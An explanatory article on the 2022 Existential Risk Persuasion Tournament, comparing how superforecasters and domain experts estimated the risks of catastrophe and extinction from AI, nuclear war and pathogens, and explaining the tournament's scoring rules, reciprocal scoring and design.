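# Why superforecasters and domain experts disagree about the risk of human extinction, and what this means for comparing risks

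## Who are superforecasters and domain experts, and why ask both about extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a forecasting competition called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the probability that artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes would kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2100. Some were superforecasters, who had a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions whose answers would be known within about two years. Others were domain experts, recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk.

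According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published in July 2023, the median domain expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Anyone who wants to rank these risks, or decide how much to spend on reducing each, has to know what the estimates mean and what qualifies either group to make them.

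### Probability as a degree of belief

Some probabilities are frequencies. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the annual risk of death from terrorism in the United States from 1970 to 2007 as 1 in 3.5 million. Nobody can count human extinctions this way. When an event has no reference class (a set of comparable past cases), a probability expresses how strongly someone believes the event will happen, given their evidence. Sceptics, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, have doubted that anyone can attach a probability to a unique event. One reply is that every event is unique in some respect, so even a frequency depends on which past cases someone chooses to treat as similar.

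Forecasts made in words hide disagreement that numbers would reveal. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean a higher chance than that.

Numbers also allow scoring. One forecast of 75% proves little whatever happens next, but over many questions researchers can measure how close a person's probabilities came to events. The usual measure is the Brier score. For each possible answer to a question, take the forecast probability and subtract it from 1 if that answer turned out true and from 0 if it did not. Then square the differences and add them up. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, give the example of someone who puts 75% on an event that then happens:

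(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

If the event had not happened, the score would have been 1.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible score is 2, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.5.

Under this rule, forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Someone who believes an event is 75% likely and says so has a 75% chance of scoring 0.125 and a 25% chance of scoring 1.125, for an expected score of 0.375. If the same person says 100% to sound decisive, or 50% to look cautious, the expected score worsens to 0.5.

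### Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment Project

According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He began collecting predictions that he could check later, eventually gathering about 29,000 from 284 subject-matter experts, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988, for example, he asked for predictions up to five years ahead on whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev, and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. The experts were overconfident, and they often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. Tetlock found less overconfidence among "foxes", who drew on many partial explanations, than among "hedgehogs", who interpreted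 events through one large theory.

Tetlock measured how experts typically forecast when little depended on accuracy, so this work doesn't prove that expert forecasts are worthless, although people often cite it as proof of that. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the exercise had no formal competition and no public winners or losers. Tetlock had to promise anonymity before wary professionals would take part. No one had yet tested how well people could forecast when they tried hard.

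That test began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, opened a four-year tournament to five academic teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers launched one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016) counts more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions across the whole tournament. The questions had fixed dates and checkable answers, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012 and whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), an article on the same tournament, reports time horizons of a few weeks to several months.

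At the end of each year, the Good Judgment Project gave the most accurate 2% of its forecasters the title of superforecaster and put them in elite teams. Their scores the following year helped separate skill from luck, because forecasters who had only been lucky should have slid back towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports no such slide in two successive years, across hundreds of questions. In the second year, five teams of twelve superforecasters beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year.

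The superforecasters' record is strong evidence of skill, but it does not show how much of their accuracy came from individual ability. They worked in teams with other very good forecasters, and teamwork alone improved accuracy in the project's experiments. They also knew they had been given a flattering title, and Tetlock and colleagues left open how well they would have done without it.

Superforecasters' edge is also not enormous in absolute terms. FRI now keeps an index of forecasting accuracy on which a perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who always answered 50% would score 50. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 62.8 for an ordinary human forecast.

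### What each group can claim about 2100

Superforecasters have a measured forecasting record and a set of working habits. The Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters to start from base rates (how often events of a given kind have happened), compare several reference classes and average independent estimates. The best of them revised their forecasts often as news came in.

Domain experts know how a particular danger works, and such knowledge helps with prediction. Mellers and colleagues found that political knowledge was one predictor of accuracy in the first two years of the IARPA tournament. They give the example of a question about United Nations recognition of Palestine. Someone who read only the headlines might have inferred from majority support in the General Assembly that recognition was imminent, but someone who knew the United Nations would also have known that the permanent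 members of the Security Council have many ways to delay a vote. A specialist in pathogens or nuclear command systems may likewise see obstacles, or routes to disaster, that a generalist would miss.

Both claims are weaker over a horizon of 78 years. No one has scored superforecasters on forecasts anywhere near that long. They also usually start from similar past cases, and here there are few. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, note that nuclear war, bioterrorism and pandemics are rare and hard to classify. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a precedent for Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, but the circumstances in 2023 were different.

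When researchers rounded superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10%, the forecasts became less accurate, which suggests that the finer distinctions carried information. But this test doesn't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, since both round to zero.

Experts face a different difficulty, because in Tetlock's early work, knowing a field did not reliably make people's forecasts about it accurate. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell fastest among hedgehogs making five-year forecasts in their own specialisms. Extinction also involves questions outside any one specialism. A virologist can judge what an engineered virus might do to a patient, but has no special authority on how governments would respond or whether remote islands would escape.

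Before the XPT, the researchers planning this new style of tournament expected superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suspected that specialists would be better at identifying early warning signs, but would also more often predict events that fitted their theories and then did not happen. They gave even odds that mixed teams would beat both groups. The short-run results have not clearly confirmed their expectation about accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes overall parity between the groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

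### Catastrophe, extinction and the size of a gap

The XPT defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. In a world of about eight billion people, that is some 800 million deaths, more than ten times the toll of the Second World War. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed perhaps a fifth of the people then alive, but over decades.

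In the XPT, extinction includes any fall of the world population below 5,000. A war that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, so it would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction because it also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Studies define it differently, and writers who overlook this make faulty comparisons. Astral Codex Ten, for instance, compares the philosopher Toby Ord's 16% estimate with the tournament's extinction figures and calls it 16 times the superforecasters' number. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over the century to 2120, so the different definition and dates account for some of that ratio.

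The published figures are mostly medians. The median is the middle forecast when a group's forecasts are ranked. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the median is 1%, while the average is 7.3%, almost entirely because of the 30% answer. Since extreme answers have little effect on the median, two groups with the same median may contain very different numbers of people who are seriously alarmed.

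A gap between small probabilities can look large or small depending on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Experts put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and superforecasters put it at 9%, a gap of 11 percentage points. For extinction, the estimates were 6% and 1%, a gap of only 5 points. But the experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction.

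Ratios are usually more informative for rare events, and researchers often calculate them from odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. For small probabilities, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. When estimates are very far apart, it is simpler to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 1% and 0.01% differ by two orders of magnitude but by less than one percentage point.

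### Why the usual kind of tournament would not do

In March 2022, three months before the XPT began, Karger and colleagues explained why the format that had worked for IARPA was badly suited to forecasting existential risk.

One reason was slow feedback. Forecasters soon learn whether they were wrong on a three-month question and can adjust, but most will never find out on a question about 2100. The researchers feared that people who don't expect to be corrected rely more on their theories. As a rough guess at how accuracy declines, they modelled long-term accuracy as short-term accuracy multiplied by *d* to the power of the square root of the number of years. With *d* at 0.75, their more pessimistic value, a forecast two years out keeps about two-thirds of its short-term accuracy and one 78 years out keeps about 8%. With *d* at 0.9, the 78-year forecast keeps about 39%. The researchers had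 no data to show which value was more realistic, and they wanted a tournament partly to gather some.

When the stakes are extreme, small differences between small probabilities can matter a great deal. Reducing the risk of a billion deaths by 2.3 percentage points, for example, saves 23 million lives in expectation. But the Brier score barely changes with differences between small probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event a one-in-a-thousand chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores would be 1.996 and 2.000. Karger and colleagues preferred a logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. Under that rule, the same two people would receive −6.9 and −13.8, and anyone who had called the event impossible would receive minus infinity.

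Some scholars wanted to penalize underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates could be fatal. Karger and colleagues refused, because a lopsided rule would reward people for exaggerating the risk. They thought policy-makers should weigh the costs of the two errors afterwards, when deciding what to do with an honest forecast.

The last difficulty was the lack of good proxies, meaning events that resolve soon and reveal something about the distant outcome. One of the researchers' own examples, whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, resolves soon and clearly but has no bearing on extinction. A question on how well AI systems will write software by 2030 looks more useful, but its link to any later disaster is a matter of judgment, and the researchers admitted that they had no objective way to check whether informed observers were choosing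 the right warning signs. Organisers therefore faced a trade-off between questions they could score and questions that mattered. Karger and colleagues proposed to ask both kinds, and to score the distant ones by paying forecasters for how well they predicted one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

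## How did the 2022 tournament work?

For about four months, superforecasters and experts in the XPT answered the same questions on a shared online platform and were paid to explain their answers to each other.

### The participants

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (An overview of the AI results that FRI published with Hadshar has the two figures the wrong way round.)

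FRI found the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Some had earned the title in the original IARPA tournament. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the rest had been top performers in the company's later tournaments.

To find experts, FRI contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. It asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered them between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 500 people applied, according to FRI's research director in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.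 AI had the most questions, so they chose the most experts for it (32). The others were 12 experts on nuclear war, 12 on biological risk, 9 on climate and 15 generalists who studied long-run risks to humanity.

The experts' experience varied widely. Some of the AI specialists were well-published researchers from leading laboratories. According to Williams, the 14 biorisk experts included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and one professor, with some people in more than one role. All the experts were volunteers, and FRI's recruiting channels probably favoured people who already worried about extinction.

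Participants counted as domain experts only on questions in their own field, so a nuclear specialist was a domain expert on nuclear war but not on AI. The domain experts' median for a single risk is therefore based on far fewer than 80 people, with about 30 for AI and about ten for nuclear war.

### The questions

The tournament had 59 questions, with target dates from 2024 to 2100. Everyone had to answer the central ones, such as how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions about possible warning signs, such as spending on the largest AI training run, and could answer more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives a total of 172 questions, probably because it counts each date and sub-question separately. For instance,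 one of the 59 questions covered biological weapons programmes in seven countries.

FRI spent roughly six months writing definitions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in earlier writing on AI, "risk" had meant anything from people being annoyed to everyone being dead, so two forecasters could give different forecasts without disagreeing.

Some questions needed a human judge even with careful wording. The test for artificial general intelligence was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. For deaths from laboratory leaks, the organisers planned to ask a panel of experts how likely each outbreak was to have started in a laboratory. If the panel said 30%, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of a leak. Forecasters therefore had to predict the panel's opinion as well as the outbreaks.

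FRI also included the short-run questions to learn whether people who forecast 2024 accurately would be accurate about 2030 and 2050, and whether accurate forecasters held distinctive views about extinction. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### The four stages

Participants began by entering their probabilities and writing a rationale that explained how they had reached each one. They did this alone, before they could see anyone else's answers, so the organisers had a record of what each group thought before any discussion.

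Next they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The expert teams drew from all the fields, so an AI researcher might have discussed bioweapons with a climate scientist. Team members read one another's rationales, revised their forecasts and sometimes answered extra questions.

In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and superforecasters and experts argued with each other directly for the first time. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, recalls that the organisers assigned each person at least 15 questions for the persuasion stages and encouraged everyone to cover more. McCluskey thought this spread the debate too thinly. People argued mainly in written comment threads, and one participant remembered a team of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames.

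Each team had to combine its members' rationales into a shared document, which FRI called a wiki. It set out the strongest argument for the team's median forecast, then the reasons someone might plausibly go lower or higher, and then the main disagreements and uncertainties. Members kept their own forecasts, and those with minority views could include their arguments in the wiki.

Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise their answers once more. For most questions the published figures are medians from this last stage, so they show what participants believed after months of exposure to the other side. By then participants had written more than five million words, which FRI's staff had to condense into summaries. Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris that the published accounts of the debate reflect the researchers' understanding of it.

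### What earned money

For questions that would resolve soon, FRI set aside part of its grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It calculated them with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts.

That would not work for 2100. Few people will change their behaviour today for a ten-dollar bonus that falls due after their death. For questions about years after 2030, FRI therefore asked each participant for three numbers:

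- the participant's own forecast;
- a prediction of the superforecasters' median forecast;
- a prediction of the domain experts' median forecast.

Only the two predictions earned money, through reciprocal scoring. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as "incentivized", which is true in that every long-run question carried a payment. But the headline estimates of extinction risk come from the participants' own forecasts, which earned no accuracy bonus. FRI had two reasons to leave these forecasts unpaid. They could be compared with earlier surveys, which had simply asked experts what they thought, and participants had no reason to move their own answers towards the crowd's. But participants also lost no money if they answered carelessly about 2100.

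According to the Forecasting Research Institute, another set of bonuses went to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. A prize for persuasion alone could have gone to someone who persuaded others to make worse forecasts. The organisers could eventually check whether an argument had moved people in the right direction on short-run questions, but not on long-run ones, so there they had to use skill at predicting the other participants' forecasts as a proxy for accuracy.

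### Reciprocal scoring with invented numbers

Suppose the question is how likely some disaster is by 2100. Dana believes the answer is 5%. She expects the superforecasters' median to be 2% and the experts' median to be 6%. When all the answers are in, the medians turn out to be 1% and 4%. Her errors are 1 and 2 percentage points, and the sum of their squares is:

(2 − 1)² + (6 − 4)² = 5

If the organisers deduct $1 from a $100 prize for each squared point, Dana gets $95. Someone who had guessed 10% for both groups would have a total of 81 + 36 = 117 and get nothing. Dana's own forecast of 5% does not affect her prize, so she can report it honestly.

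This is meant to give Dana a reason to study the disaster, because careful people's forecasts should follow the evidence. If a historical record supports a forecast of 4%, and Dana expects the other participants to find that record, then finding it herself is a good way to predict their forecasts.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) examines this argument with a simple game. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and all three win a prize if their answers match. With no effort they would say zero, after a quick search 100 million, and after serious modelling 500 million. If all three give the same one of these answers, they win, and none of them gains by changing their answer alone. Game theorists call each of these three outcomes an equilibrium, and two of them take little or no effort to reach.

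Suppose that Anna always does the work, and that Bob and Charlie know that someone in the game does. A lazy answer can no longer match everyone else's, so Bob and Charlie have to do the modelling too, and 500 million is the only equilibrium left. This result assumes that everyone expects serious research to lead to the same answer. That is reasonable for tomorrow's temperature but much less so for extinction by 2100, because people who had spent years on the subject still disagreed.

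*Reciprocal Scoring* also gives a more general model. Each forecaster puts in some effort *e* and receives a noisy signal θᵢ about the true answer θ. The signal is right on average and has variance 1/*e*, so more effort makes it more precise. The forecaster then chooses a forecast *f* to maximise

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for being close to the average, and C(*e*) is the cost of the effort. The best forecast is a weighted average of two expectations:

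f = (α·E[θ | θᵢ] + π·E[f̄ | θᵢ]) / (α + π)

The forecaster's best estimate of the truth is the signal θᵢ. Other people's signals also centre on the truth, so if they report them honestly, θᵢ is also the best estimate of their average. The forecaster therefore reports θᵢ. With many forecasters, the expected loss is then (α + π)/*e* + C(*e*), so a larger prize makes more effort worthwhile.

This argument assumes that the signals are right on average. Reciprocal scoring can discourage carelessness, but it cannot detect an error that the whole panel shares. Suppose everyone has read the same misleading article, which makes every signal too low by the same amount. The average forecast is then too low by that amount too, so each person is as close to it as before and the organisers pay out the same prizes.

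### When it pays to know the crowd

A participant can also predict a group well by knowing its members. Suppose Eli knows from years of discussing forecasts with other superforecasters that they usually give very low probabilities to unprecedented events. Without reading anything about the disaster, Eli correctly predicts that the group will say 1%, and gets a perfect score on that part of the question even if the real risk is 10%.

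Something like this may have happened in the XPT. Superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts, but Hadshar reports that the difference came from their predictions of other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so familiarity is a plausible explanation. High scorers also tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, and a reader unaware of this explanation might take their scores as a sign that the low estimates were right.

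Karger and colleagues had anticipated several other problems. A forecaster who thinks the panel is biased does best by predicting the biased answer, and one who has information the panel lacks does best by ignoring it. People might also be lazy, or agree on answers with a friend on the other team. Their remedies were to recruit people with strong records, make everyone contribute visibly to the discussion, keep team membership anonymous and use large teams. For example, if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

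The choice of panel also matters. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gives the example of a forecaster who has to predict what a random person in New York would say about a complicated question. The sensible prediction might be 50%, whatever the evidence.

### The earlier experiments

Before the XPT, Karger and colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. In early June 2021 they asked members of the public ten questions about 30 June, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. They excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed the survey or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284 people.

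The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, the five people whose answers were closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. In the second, the same prizes would go to the five whose answers were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The researchers told the third group, a control, that the winners would be chosen at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

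| Group | People | Error of middle estimate | Error across full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (prizes by lot) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for closeness to outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The figures are group median scores, and lower is better. Zero is the control group's average, and one unit is its standard deviation, a measure of how much its members' scores varied. The main measure was the error of each person's middle estimate. The two paid groups had practically identical scores on it, and both beat the control group.

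On the second measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring. Participants gave five estimates for each question, ranging from a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The measure was the sum of the squared distances between these estimates and the outcome. This penalises anyone who honestly reports a wide range, because they could improve their expected score by giving the same number five times. The result is therefore weak evidence against reciprocal scoring.

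The larger limitation is that all the outcomes were less than four weeks away and most had recent data to extrapolate from. The superforecasters on the panel were the most accurate group in the experiment, so anyone who predicted their forecasts well was bound to come fairly close to the truth. Nobody knows whether predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, or of experts, would bring people similarly close to the truth about 2100.

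In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Forecasters earned more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020 (1 would be an identical ranking).

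Their estimates of the death toll, however, were too low. Assuming no new policy, the median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The real figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and just under 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. Good forecasters who were trying to predict one another's estimates were nearly all too optimistic about 2021, and reciprocal scoring did not reveal the error.

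Nineteen of the forecasters in that study completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Forecasters had to give a single number as both their own belief and their prediction of the other team's forecast. The XPT avoided this conflict by asking for the two separately.

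Later work supports using such predictions for a more modest purpose, identifying skilled forecasters. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes them as almost as good as real outcomes for this purpose. But that evidence also comes from questions that researchers could eventually score.

### Why nobody debated the worst pandemics

The XPT treated catastrophe and extinction from pathogens differently from every other risk because the organisers worried about information hazards (true information that could help someone do harm). A participant trying to win a prize for persuasion might have described in detail how an engineered virus could kill billions of people. Hadshar attributes the concern to FRI's funders.

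FRI therefore left these questions out of the four stages. It asked them in surveys before and after the tournament, where participants gave numbers without written reasons. It asked about engineered and natural pathogens separately. When FRI quotes a single figure for biological extinction risk, that figure is the sum of a group's two medians, which may differ from the median the group would have given for the combined risk.

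Participants did discuss less extreme biological dangers. The main tournament had 14 questions on the subject, three of them compulsory. One was how likely a pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, which is about 80 million people and a tenth of the threshold for a catastrophe. Others covered laboratory leaks, bioweapons, disease surveillance and malaria deaths. Participants argued at length about how hard it is to engineer a dangerous virus, but they never had to explain in writing why such a virus would or would not kill almost everyone.

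The samples were also small. All 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only 73 and 7 completed the second. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so one person changing their mind can change it a lot. Williams checked whether dropout explained the changes between the surveys and found the same broad pattern among people who had answered both.

Superforecasters and domain experts read and answered each other's arguments about extinction from AI and nuclear war, and their forecasts still differed at the end. They never debated whether pathogens could cause extinction, so the remaining gap on that risk doesn't show that discussion failed to close it.

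## How far apart were the two groups on AI, nuclear war and pathogens?

For almost every disaster in the XPT, domain experts gave higher final forecasts than superforecasters. The table shows each group's median forecast for 2100. The last column is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters' median.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
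|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe, AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 4 | 2 |
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe, natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| Extinction, AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.48 | 7.4 |
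| Extinction, engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 | 100 |
| Extinction, natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.008 | 5.6 |

The Forecasting Research Institute published the all-cause medians when it announced the results. Hadshar gives the medians for AI, and Williams gives those for pathogens. The nuclear figures come from the institute's account of its nuclear questions. Eighty-eight superforecasters answered the questions on AI and nuclear weapons. The expert medians come from 30 people on AI catastrophe, 29 on AI extinction, 13 on nuclear weapons and 7 on pathogens.

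FRI asked about all causes in a separate question, so the other rows need not add up to that total. The superforecasters' median extinction risks for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, plus 0.0043% for natural causes other than disease, add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes. They may have left room for dangers that FRI did not list, but medians for separate risks can also add up to less than the median total when no risk is missing. For example, if one forecaster gives 3% to AI alone, another gives 3% to nuclear war alone, and a third gives 3% to pathogens alone, the median for each risk is zero, although all three forecasters put the total at 3%.

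### Percentage points and ratios

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI, by 9.9 points for catastrophe and 2.6 for extinction. As a ratio, the largest gap was on extinction from engineered pathogens, which superforecasters put at 1 in 10,000 and experts at 1 in 100. On that measure AI extinction hardly stands out from nuclear extinction, with ratios of 7.9 and 7.4. (Hadshar describes the AI ratios as around four for catastrophe and ten for extinction, but dividing the medians gives 5.6 and 7.9.)

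The difference in expected deaths depends on the gap in percentage points between the two groups' forecasts. In a world of eight billion people, that gap amounts to about 210 million expected deaths for extinction from AI and about 79 million for extinction from engineered pathogens.

The hundredfold ratio is much less certain than the others because its expert figure comes from only seven people. If they were a random sample of biorisk experts, each would have an even chance of answering above the median of the whole profession. All seven would then fall on the same side of that median only 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%, of the time, so the range from their lowest answer to their highest would contain it 98.4% of the time. Leaving out the two extreme answers reduces this to 87.5%, so a standard 95% confidence interval would have to cover the whole range. Even that interval assumes random sampling,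 and these seven were volunteers.

The ratio also depends on when FRI asked. According to Williams, superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell roughly tenfold between the surveys before and after the tournament, while the experts' median rose slightly. The ratio was therefore probably closer to ten than to a hundred at the start. The experts who stayed to the end were clearly more worried than the typical superforecaster, but 100 is not a reliable estimate of the gap between superforecasters and biorisk experts in general.

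### From catastrophe to extinction

The two groups' forecasts differ by a larger ratio for extinction than for catastrophe. For humanity to go extinct from some cause, that cause must first produce a catastrophe, which must then kill nearly everyone. Dividing a group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction.

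| Cause | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9% | 6.9% | 3.7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.3% | 33% | 27 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.5 |

The ratio for extinction is the ratio for catastrophe multiplied by the ratio in this table. For AI, that is 5.6 × 1.4, or about 7.9. The groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and gave fairly similar odds that such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. For nuclear weapons, the ratio is 2 × 3.7 = 7.4, so more of the disagreement was about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. For engineered pathogens, it is 3.8 × 27, or about 100. Most of that gap was also about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction, although the groups disagreed more about the chance of a catastrophe than they did for nuclear weapons.

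These percentages are approximate. The median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction may come from different people, so it's possible that no participant believed any of these percentages. But the nuclear result fits the Forecasting Research Institute's interpretation that the groups may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter (global cooling caused by soot from burning cities) than about the chance of conflict.

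Forecasts of smaller nuclear events also fit this pattern. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, and experts gave 4.5%. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 97.3% that no country or group would use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030, and experts gave 93.4%. Both groups thought Russia was the most likely to do so, with superforecasters giving it a 1% chance and experts 1.9%. Only four or five nuclear experts answered these optional questions.

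According to the same account, superforecasters expected more nuclear proliferation than experts did, but less nuclear conflict. The claim about proliferation rests on very few expert forecasts. Superforecasters expected 12,900 warheads worldwide in 2030, while the expert figure of 10,390 is one person's forecast. The median forecast for the number of countries with nuclear weapons in 2050 was 11 among superforecasters and 10 among the three experts who answered.

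FRI also reported nuclear forecasts from experts in other fields, from generalists who studied long-run risks, and from 478 members of the public.

| Group | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% |
| Generalists on long-run risks | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Public | 10% | 2% |

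Experts of every kind put the probability of nuclear catastrophe at 7% or 8%. Nuclear specialists' forecasts were twice as high as superforecasters', but probably not because of their special knowledge of nuclear weapons, since AI and climate experts gave similar forecasts. Experts differed more on the risk of extinction from nuclear war, where forecasts by those from other fields were roughly midway, in ratio terms, between those of superforecasters and nuclear specialists.

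### Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

Every participant forecast the main AI and nuclear risks for three dates. Each cell below gives the superforecasters' median, then the experts', then the ratio.

| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01%, 0.35% (35) | 0.73%, 5% (6.8) | 2.13%, 12% (5.6) |
| AI extinction | 0.0001%, 0.02% (200) | 0.03%, 1.1% (37) | 0.38%, 3% (7.9) |
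| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5%, 1% (2) | 1.83%, 3.4% (1.9) | 4%, 8% (2) |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.001%, 0.02% (20) | 0.01%, 0.12% (12) | 0.074%, 0.55% (7.4) |

The specialists' forecast of AI extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about 8 times for 2100, while the gap between them grew from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the specialists as more pessimistic, "especially on long-run threats" from AI. That is true of the gap in percentage points but not of the ratio.

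The gap changes partly because experts thought the danger was closer, as well as greater. Their forecast of AI extinction by 2050 was 37% of their forecast for 2100, while the superforecasters' forecast for 2050 was only 8% of theirs for 2100. But the 200-fold gap compares one in 5,000 with one in a million, and both groups may simply have meant "almost certainly not".

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts of nuclear catastrophe stays near two throughout. Nuclear weapons already existed, so the groups could disagree only about their use, whereas a forecast about AI in 2030 also depended on how quickly the technology would improve.

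After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, to separate their views on AI's danger from their views on how fast it would progress. AGI here meant cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour or would transform the world as profoundly. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the 20 or so AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain at most a small part of the disagreement.

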